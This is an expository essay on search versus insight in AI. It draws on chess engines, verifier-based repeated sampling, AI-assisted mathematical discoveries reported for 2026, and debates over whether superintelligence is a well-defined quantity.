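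In another experiment, researchers gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 percent of the time. The researchers then rotated the colour space, so that each code had a wrong name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have seen these pairs in training, yet it scored 36 percent. When they paired codes and names at random, it scored 13 percent. This suggests that the model used the structure of the colour space, although its accuracy was low.

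Some critics suggest a looser kind of table that retrieves the nearest match. A translation program that had stored "kitten" but not "kitty" might match the two words by their shared letters and give the same French word, *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a program has to represent the features that make two inputs similar, so it is no longer just returning stored answers.

Shieber's arithmetic gives a simpler reason to reject the idea of a complete table. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. If English carries one bit of information per character, there are about 1.8 × 10^13 plausible prompts of 44 characters, so the model could not store even a one-bit reply to each.

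This doesn't rule out extensive memorisation. Yetman cites evidence that larger models memorise more, especially text that appears often in their training data. Block imagined a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks for everything else. A language model could resemble that hybrid on familiar questions and work out its answers to others. A correct answer to a question that appeared in its training data is therefore weak evidence that the model used either method.

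New questions are a better test, but they do not show which method a system used. Yetman imagines a woman, Maha, driving home along a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, so she has no memorised route to follow. If she arrives, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a rule such as always turning right. To find out which, we would have to know what happened during the drive. Yetman therefore recommends examining a model's internal states and altering them to see whether its behaviour changes as expected, as researchers did in the arithmetic studies.

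## Computation and insight in chess and mathematics

Engineers can count the positions a chess program examined, so it is easier to find out how the program chose its move than how Maha reached the school. For this reason, most of the measurements in a second dispute, over whether enough computation amounts to insight, come from chess. Some people think a machine that examines enough possibilities needs no insight, while others think speed helps only if the machine already has a good way of choosing which possibilities to examine.

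### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. It came close to 200 million, the speed popular accounts often give, in quiet positions, and its highest sustained speed was 330 million.

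Even 126 million positions a second is far too slow for exhaustive search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are 30^12, or about 5 × 10^17, ways to play the next twelve moves, counting each player's moves separately. Examining them all at that speed would take about 134 years. Yet Deep Blue could search every line to roughly that depth in three minutes, by examining about 23 billion positions.

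Deep Blue avoided most of the work through alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering a second move. If it would lose a rook to the first reply it examines, it can reject the second move without examining the other 29 replies, because the opponent already has a way to make that move worse than the first. Like the comparison in the Held–Karp algorithm, pruning never discards anything that could change the result. If the program always examined the strongest reply first, it could search twelve moves ahead by examining only about 1.5 billion positions. Because move order matters so much, Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones.

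Campbell and colleagues also wanted the machine to search some lines of play more deeply than others. An earlier version had lost a correspondence game to Mike Valvo, who looked much further ahead than it did. Deep Blue therefore gave up about two moves of uniform depth to follow sequences of forced moves further.

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by four points to two. Its designers decided that its search was already good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on its evaluation function, which scores how good a position is. The function went from about 6,400 features, such as trapped pieces and the safety of the king, to more than 8,000. But the designers also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so the rematch result does not show which change mattered more.

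### AlphaZero and Stockfish

People supplied Deep Blue's judgement, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero developed its own by playing against itself. It started with only the rules of chess, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. According to VentureBeat, training took nine hours on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised processors.

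AlphaZero's trained network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. AlphaZero combines these outputs with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many continuations from the current position. In each continuation, the search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that it has rarely tried (Silver et al., 2018). It therefore spends most of its time on promising moves but still tries the others sometimes.

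DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with roughly 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. ChessBase gives figures of 80,000 and 70 million for an earlier match in 2017. AlphaZero won both matches. In the later one, according to chess24, it won 155 games and lost six. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which meant examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's, but it lost with a thirtieth.

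| Player | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 7.6 billion a minute |
| Stockfish, 2018 | 3.6 billion a minute |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | 3.6 million a minute |
| Human grandmaster | About 100 per move |

Demis Hassabis estimated the last figure, and it matches what Newell and Simon wrote about grandmasters in the 1970s. By their standard, AlphaZero is much more intelligent than Stockfish, and a grandmaster is more intelligent than either, at least in how few positions each needs to examine.

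However, AlphaZero is less efficient than its position count suggests. It searched a thousandth as many positions as the 2018 version of Stockfish, but it used far more arithmetic on each new one because it ran the position through a network with tens of millions of parameters.

### Playing without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess with judgement alone. They collected the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. Their program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the highest-rated one, without working through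 the opponent's replies.

In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so it could not have done this by memorising answers.

Against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations. People often resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on and may still avoid defeat. Programs may also be better at exploiting occasional tactical mistakes. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

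The program also used some search during play. The network rates a forced win in three moves and a forced win in five as equally certain, so it can drift between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all appeared to have a more than 99 percent chance of winning, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

A modest amount of search makes a good network much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among the programs, AlphaZero's evaluation network was rated 1992 on its own and 2470 with 400 simulated continuations per move. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas, rose from 2418 to 2858. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 440 points higher should score about 93 percent, counting each draw as half a win.

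### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that plays chess without explicit search may still have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in the part of Leela that proposes moves. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could alter the numbers for one square and see how the network's choice of move changed.

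Researchers found that the squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the Leela chess network's choice of first move. Some parts of the network carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones. The researchers also trained a small program, called a probe, to read the network's internal numbers. In positions where Leela identified a single best line, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy.

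*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles for which the network "forgets" the solution, and concluded that learned preferences can override look-ahead that is still working.

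These findings make the contrast between search and judgement less sharp. Training can apparently build a short search into what looks like instant judgement. Ruoss and colleagues studied a different network, which may not look ahead, although they note that deeper networks may have room for step-by-step calculation.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods built on experts' knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge can get in the way of further progress. Sutton drew this conclusion from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

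Sutton counted both search and learning as uses of computation, and did not claim that the program that searches most will win. Chess provides a good argument against that narrower idea. AlphaZero beat a program that examined a thousand times as many positions, and Deep Blue's designers thought their machine needed to evaluate positions better more than it needed to search better. But AlphaZero's ability to evaluate positions also came from computation, since it learned through hours of training rather than from grandmasters.

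A better objection is that human design still matters. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a network adapted for chess. It recognises fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely, although ordinary calculation does not look far enough ahead to identify them. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks outplay their own general-purpose networks of similar size while using less computation. Sutton could answer that this advantage will be temporary, but that reply makes his lesson hard to test at any particular time.

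Chess shows that computation during training can produce good judgement. It is less clear how far test-time computation, which a system uses while solving a problem, can make up for poor judgement. The answer depends on how good the system's initial guesses are.

### Repeated sampling with a verifier

Suppose a system makes k attempts at a problem, and each has an independent probability p of being right. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

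1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a verifier can identify a correct answer, a search only has to produce one once. Suppose the goal is a 20-city tour under 3,000 kilometres, and only one of the 6.1 × 10^16 possible tours is that short. The table compares blind guessing with two systems that use some knowledge of the problem to guess.

| Attempts | Blind guessing | Right 1 time in 1,000 | Right 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
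| 1 | 1 in 6 × 10^16 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 6 × 10^14 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 6 × 10^13 | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6 × 10^12 | 99.995% | Almost 100% |

Exhaustive search does slightly better than blind guessing because it never tries the same tour twice, but over so few attempts the difference is negligible.

When the chance of success is small, it is roughly the number of guesses times the chance that each one is right, so making each guess ten times as likely to be right has the same effect as making ten times as many guesses. More computation can therefore replace a tenfold improvement in judgement, and often a thousandfold one. It cannot replace the improvement from blind guessing to a system that is right once in 100 attempts, which is a factor of about 600 trillion. Finding the tour takes about 56 bits of optimisation power. Such a system's judgement provides about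 49 of them, and trying 100 times provides the other seven.

A system that is usually wrong can look almost infallible if it has a verifier and enough attempts. But more attempts do not help if its chance of solving a problem is zero, and an average success rate can hide this. Suppose a model gets 1 percent of 100 problems right at the first attempt. If it has a 1 percent chance on each problem, it will solve about 63 of them when given 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem and never solves the others, it will still solve only one.

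The verifier also has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in a million is right and the verifier accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, it will accept about a thousand wrong answers for every right one. This is one reason the method suits mathematics, where a computer can check some kinds of answer with certainty.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI model helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous mathematical problem whose answer is especially easy to check. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which add and multiply several numbers to produce the same number of new ones. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another polynomial map reverses it by turning (x, y) into (x − y², y).

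The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. For the map above, it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at some point, the map is reversible near that point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. The conjecture that the answer is yes stood for 87 years, and in that time well-known mathematicians published proofs of it that turned out to contain errors.

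On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map that disproves the conjecture in three dimensions. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, soon published a computer-checked proof that it works. The map turns (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

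```
First:   (1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
Second:  y + 3x (1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)
Third:   2x - 3x^2 y - x^3 z
```

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, estimated how hard such a map would be to find blindly. The longest of the three formulas has degree seven, meaning that its largest term multiplies seven variables together. Calculating the determinant involves differentiating the formulas, which lowers their degree to at most six, and then multiplying three of the results, so in general the determinant could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has C(21, 3) = 1,330 coefficients.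 All except the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations. (Tao's post prints 1,299, a slip in the arithmetic.)

A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map with three such components has 360. Tao compared the number of equations with 120, but even 360 is far fewer than the number of equations. He concluded that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the example.

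The conclusion is right, but the count alone does not establish it. The equations are far from independent, since the map that turns (x, y, z) into (x + y^7, y, z) also satisfies all 1,329 of them, as do infinitely many others like it. The number of candidates is a more direct obstacle. Multiplied out, Alpöge's map has 16 terms, with whole-number coefficients between −3 and 12. Even a searcher who knew that the answer had 16 terms, and tried only whole numbers from −12 to 12, would have about 3 × 10^49 maps to test, which would take about 10^33 years at a billion maps a second.

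### The structure behind the counterexample

The search becomes much smaller if the searcher knows what kind of map to look for. If we double x, halve y and divide z by four, the three outputs of Alpöge's map are multiplied by 1/4, 1/2 and 2, respectively. Tao discussed this kind of symmetry with ChatGPT while trying to understand the example.

Only 16 terms are possible in a map with this symmetry if its components have the same degrees as Alpöge's (seven, six and four) and contain no power of z above the first. They are the same 16 terms that appear in Alpöge's map. The symmetry also removes most of the equations, so the problem shrinks from 360 unknowns and 1,329 equations to 16 unknowns and at most 18 equations, which is small enough to attack with algebra. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen similarly found that a few simple properties explain which terms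 appear, though not their coefficients.

Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derived the coefficients by hand. Van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, started from the fact that no component of a reversible polynomial map can be a product of two simpler polynomials. A map with a constant determinant and a third component such as

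x + x²y + x³z = x(1 + xy + x²z)

would therefore disprove the conjecture. Van den Essen assumed that the other two components contained no higher power of z than the first, and then made the determinant's coefficients vanish one group at a time, choosing the simplest solution at each step. Eventually only one unknown number, λ, remained, and it had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The solution, λ = −2/3, gives Alpöge's map apart from a change of scale.

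The derivation uses only elementary mathematics, but it benefits from hindsight. Van den Essen chose the third component after seeing Alpöge's, which has the same form. Someone who did not know that a counterexample existed would have had little reason to pursue this choice over thousands of others.

Tao's own explanation makes the map seem less of a coincidence. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Most cubics can arise in three ways. For example, (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic, with t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3 as the linear factor. Multiplication is therefore a three-to-one map and has no inverse.

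Near any particular pair of factors, however, the multiplication can be reversed. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly from 1, 2 and 3, so a person who knows that the linear factor's root was near 1 can still tell which root belongs to it. This fails only if the linear factor shares a root with the quadratic, and Tao adds a condition that rules out such pairs.

This map is reversible near every point but not as a whole, as a counterexample must be. But its inputs are pairs of polynomials, not points in ordinary three-dimensional space. The two factors have five coefficients in total. Tao's condition removes one degree of freedom, and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another, leaving three. If we fix the right coefficient, three ordinary coordinates describe all the remaining pairs, and the result is essentially Alpöge's map.

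Tao called this last step a miracle and did not have a fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. In August, *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) gave an explanation that does not depend on a choice of coordinates. It also mentions an early geometric account of the example, which was found using AI and posted a day after Alpöge's announcement.

Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, credits David Speyer with another explanation, which uses tangent lines. From a point outside a parabola, one can draw two lines that just touch the curve. For a suitable cubic curve there are usually three, so a map that takes a position on a tangent line to a point in the plane is three-to-one. Normally such a map folds the plane along the curve, where the determinant is zero. A further change of variables pushes the fold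 out to infinity, so the determinant is never zero.

These ideas quickly led to more examples. The day after Alpöge's announcement, Gallagher had a method for producing maps that send any chosen number of points, three or more, to the same point. Gao extended the tangent idea to four and five dimensions, with help from Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex.

### Search or insight?

Mathematicians disagreed about what the discovery showed. Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that it had not changed his view of what AI could do. He said AI would find any short counterexample that people had missed because searching was tedious. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that Blumberg still considered the discovery a significant achievement. *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, republished by Monash Lens, also describes the main difficulty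 as finding a good way through an enormous space of possible maps.

Blumberg and Tao do not necessarily contradict each other. Tao's argument rules out blind search among general maps of degree seven, but Blumberg may have meant a more selective search. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) takes a middle view, suggesting that the model combined intuition from training with extensive computational search.

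We would need to know how the model found the map to decide between these accounts. If it chose the symmetry first and then solved a small set of equations, the main achievement was choosing where to look. If it went through thousands of symmetries and simple forms, persistence mattered more, although it would still have had to come up with the right family. Van den Essen wrote in September that it was unclear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the use of AI. The structure that mathematicians discovered afterwards shows that the map can be found through insight, but it doesn't show whether the model found it that way.

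Some mathematicians felt that the discovery lacked an explanation. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Kevin Buzzard said that understanding something means making it fit in your brain so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Alpöge's formula alone does not provide that understanding, but Tao's account, which appeared on the same day as Roytburg's article, does. Evidently, a person or a machine can find a result before anyone has the understanding that would make it seem natural.

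### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

More is known about how AI solved a harder problem that September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly. OpenAI's agents proved that it need not, because under a smooth outside force the equations can produce speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

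OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, with some trying to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to turn it into a form a computer could check.

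To find the proof, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million tokens or roughly a hundred novels each. That is a huge amount of work, but negligible compared with what blind enumeration would require. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows a trillion four-word sequences, and the agents did not write enough to cover even those. The proof was far longer than four words, so they could only have found it by being extremely selective.

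The process also differed from simple repeated sampling. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof but can't determine whether a partial idea is worth pursuing, so the agents had to judge that themselves. What one group learned could also improve another group's next attempt, so p in the formula did not stay the same from one attempt to the next.

Two months earlier, in *Brute intelligence*, Benn Stancil (2026) had proposed the title phrase as a name for this kind of work. Stancil was writing about the Jacobian counterexample and a second conjecture, which Dmitry Rybin had disproved with ChatGPT. Rybin's first message included the instruction "You should do a breakthrough", and the next three mostly told the model to keep going. Stancil compared ordinary brute force to a million monkeys at typewriters, and brute intelligence to a million scientists in a million laboratories who make educated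 guesses, test them, learn from the results and try again.

The phrase fits the Navier–Stokes work better than the case that inspired it, because OpenAI has described how its agents worked. It also helps explain why both sides of the dispute can claim the result. Each guess required some judgement, but success may have required far more guesses than any group of people could make in 88 hours.

Some of that judgement came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. By 2023 the two had used it on a version of the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the outside force in their solution was not smooth enough for the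 prize problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of that problem, called them the heroes of the story.

The agents therefore did not have to discover the general approach, but they obtained the smooth force that had been missing. A separate team, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had used AI to solve several closely related problems by building on the same method. Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI's work benefited from the team's.

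Stancil also asked how being smarter differs from being fast enough. For a single problem with a reliable verifier, the result may be the same, but the amount of computation needed for further progress differs greatly. When the chance of success is small, doubling the number of independent attempts at most doubles that chance, while one good idea can raise it more than any realistic amount of hardware could.

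According to OpenAI, nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours early in the project. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. During the project, it also replaced the model with a version that had been trained further. Because all three changes happened within a few days, the agents' success does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI could investigate this by running the old model with the Euler solution and the new model without it, using the same number of agents each time.

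## Whether superhuman brainpower is a well-defined quantity

Being "far more intelligent than us" could come from several advantages, as could OpenAI's success with the Navier–Stokes equations. A mind might think faster, work as many copies, remember more, search better or have better concepts. These advantages have very different effects, so it isn't obvious that they add up to a single quantity.

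### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) used the word for a general-purpose mind far better than even the ablest people at every important kind of thinking. He counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom among the abilities that make up intelligence. He listed several advantages machines could have. An artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one, and each new copy of a machine can start with everything its predecessors knew. Machines might also have better architectures and learning algorithms, which Bostrom called "qualitative" advantages. He thought these would be harder to predict than gains in processing power and memory, but perhaps more important.

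Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. At a million times human speed, a year of thought would take 32 seconds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. We can describe the first two with numbers, such as the rate of thought or the number of minds, but the definition of the third relies on the word "smarter", which itself needs explaining.

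### Five ways to load a van

A single task can show how much these advantages differ. Suppose a firm wants to load a van with parcels that weigh exactly 1,000 kg in total. Each parcel either goes or stays, so every extra parcel doubles the number of possible selections. With 40 parcels to choose from, there are about 1.1 trillion selections, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs 18 minutes to check them all. The table shows how many parcels it could handle in the same time after various improvements.

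| Improvement | Parcels |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A thousand times the speed | 50 |
| A million copies | 60 |
| A method that stores about 275 billion weights | 74 |
| A method that uses the fact that all weights are whole kilograms | About a billion |

A thousandfold increase in speed allows for only ten more parcels, because 2^10 is 1,024. A million copies can divide the selections among themselves, which allows for 20 more.

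The third improvement combines better search with more memory. The program splits 74 parcels into two groups of 37, makes a sorted list of the weights of every selection from each group, and looks for one weight from each list that add up to 1,000 kg. This replaces 2^74 selections with two lists of 2^37. The extra memory would not have helped the original program. Extra speed also helps the new method more, because its work doubles only once for every two parcels added. A thousandfold speed-up now adds about 20 parcels instead of ten, provided the memory grows by a similar factor.

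The last improvement comes from a better concept. If every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, two selections with the same total weight are interchangeable, so the program only has to record which totals from 0 to 1,000 kg it can make and update that record for each new parcel. This takes about 1,000 steps per parcel, so 40 parcels need about 40,000 steps instead of a trillion.

But if the firm weighed its parcels to the nearest billionth of a gram, there would be 10^15 possible totals, and for 40 parcels this method would be slower than trying every selection. A fast machine without the concept would then beat a slow one that had it. Which machine is better depends on the parcels, so neither is a fixed number of times more intelligent than the other.

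Speed and copies are equally useful here because the program can check selections in any order. Copies help much less if each step depends on the result of the one before. Neither shortens time spent waiting. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a research project's time, researchers who thought a thousand times faster would finish only about 9.9 times sooner, and infinitely fast ones would finish ten times sooner. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

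### Does the word explain anything?

Some sceptics think that the word "intelligence" adds nothing to predictions about future AI. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, Alexander Kruel replaced "intelligence" with "magic" in claims such as the one that a superhuman intelligence could use the internet to gain control of physical machinery. He argued that the new sentences were exactly as informative as the old ones. Kruel did not object to saying that a machine sorts a list by a particular algorithm, because that describes the method, which is left unexplained if we say only that the machine succeeds through intelligence.

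A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* replied that a term can distinguish between causes without explaining how they work. If a cheetah wins a race because it is fast, we still know nothing about its muscles, but we know that it didn't win through a head start or cheating. Similarly, saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out larger armies, better weapons and luck as the explanation.

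A second commenter asked how anyone would tell skill from luck. One in 16 ordinary generals would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance. Suppose a brilliant general always wins. A general with four straight victories is then 94 percent likely to be brilliant if half of all generals are, but only 14 percent likely if one in a hundred is. Evidence from many varied tasks would soon distinguish skill from luck, so the commenters' defence works well for a system with a long record but is weaker for a machine that nobody has built. Kruel was right that a prediction about such a machine should describe the steps by which it would succeed.

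### Can computation force conceptual revolutions?

Kruel also doubts that extra computing power would produce fundamentally new ideas. He imagines a Babylonian mathematician uploaded into a supercomputer, and sees no reason to expect this person to discover modern physics by brute force, because nothing in the space of possible ideas shows which ones are missing.

Lance Fortnow makes a similar argument about P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he compares having language models work on this question to asking many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because there is too much to discover on the way.

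The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because people with much the same brains as those cavemen eventually reached the moon, after thousands of generations had accumulated the necessary concepts, instruments and measurements. The Babylonian's successors developed physics in the same way. Both examples are good reasons not to expect much from one isolated mind that only thinks faster, but they are weak evidence against what a large group could achieve by running experiments, keeping its discoveries and building on them.

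The van example shows the same difference. A program that only tries selections will never discover that equal totals are interchangeable, however fast it runs, but a system that can also detect patterns and write new programs might.

Recent results partly support this more optimistic view. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's AI solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it tried, and none of the results made progress toward resolving P versus NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he thought AI that could fill in the details of his proofs was a distant dream, and he had not imagined that AI would find proofs itself within five years. He no longer tries to predict which problem will be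 solved next, but he still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own.

A reader of Computational Complexity questioned that confidence, since AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. The reader pointed to the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. A proof had to rule out any denser arrangement, which must once have seemed hopeless, but mathematicians found one with techniques that didn't exist in Kepler's time. The disagreement is therefore about two things nobody knows, how many new concepts a proof needs and how quickly AI can develop them.

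### Universal explainers and better equipment

The physicist David Deutsch argues that nothing could surpass people in kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, who can understand anything that has an explanation. Any general-purpose computer can run the same programs as any other if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch argues that human thought is universal in a similar way. He thinks that claiming some truth is forever beyond human understanding is no better than appealing to the supernatural. An artificial mind could think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to improve their speed and memory too.

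Deutsch may be right about what people could eventually understand, but this leaves out how long it would take them. A person who checked one selection every second would need about 35,000 years to try every selection from 40 parcels. Someone using the table of totals at the same rate could finish in 11 hours. If a machine regularly found such methods centuries before people did, its advantage would be enormous, even if people could understand them all afterwards.

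A related argument is that "superintelligence" only describes ordinary intelligence with better equipment. On this view, faster processors, larger memories and instant copying extend what a mind can do, as a crane extends what a person can lift, but do not introduce a new kind of thought. Its proponents expect advanced AI to make familiar mistakes faster and on a larger scale.

The equipment argument is useful against vague claims that superintelligent thought would be beyond all comprehension. But its conclusion depends on how finely we divide thought into operations. All the programs in the van example add, store and compare numbers, so at that level the table of totals introduces no new operation. Yet it reduces a trillion steps to 40,000 on the same computer. Better concepts can therefore produce a larger gain than any realistic improvement in equipment.

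Some who make the equipment argument add that we would have no reason to call a machine's answer intelligent if nobody could explain it to people, even in principle. OpenAI's October refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis for 3-SAT offers some evidence on whether people can follow a machine's reasoning. In *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, written for China Science Daily, 许 (2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped to formulate the hypothesis, found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable. Impagliazzo and his colleagues prepared a clearer version before publication, and a working group plans to write a proof that people can read in full.

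Anthropic published its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The website hosting the paper labels it as mainly AI-generated text, with "some parts" understood by humans. Computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simplification. People understood the result quickly, as Deutsch would expect, although AI had found it first. A result that took people decades to understand would be a more severe test of his view.

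### Hardness as a replacement for intelligence

Other sceptics focus on the difficulty of problems rather than the intelligence of minds. *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that intelligence has no technical definition that would let anyone prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Hardness, by contrast, is a precise concept in complexity theory. A hardness result gives a lower limit on the number of steps any algorithm needs to solve a problem, so it applies to a superintelligent machine as much as to a person.

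Pebblebed gives three examples of hard problems: the travelling salesman problem, finding values that make a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. It argues that such problems are so common that an AI would be constrained by them everywhere, just as people are. It also recommends using hard problems as barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages.

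The complaint about definitions is too strong. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency are mathematical definitions, and Leike and Hutter proved theorems about the first. But both definitions depend on a choice of reference machine, and nobody can calculate either score exactly. Pebblebed is right that there is no agreed quantity called intelligence that could settle arguments about what AI will be able to do.

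The claim about hardness holds only if the supposed limits apply to every algorithm and an AI would have to solve the hard versions of these problems to do what people fear or hope. Events in 2026 weakened the first condition, and the second was already doubtful.

### The refuted exponential-time hypothesis

Most hardness results rest on unproven assumptions. P is the set of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Pebblebed's three examples, in their standard yes-or-no forms, are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but, as Pebblebed acknowledges, nobody has proved it.

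The exponential-time hypothesis went further. Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is some c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm brings the main factor in the running time down to

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n),

where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c, and the hypothesis is false.

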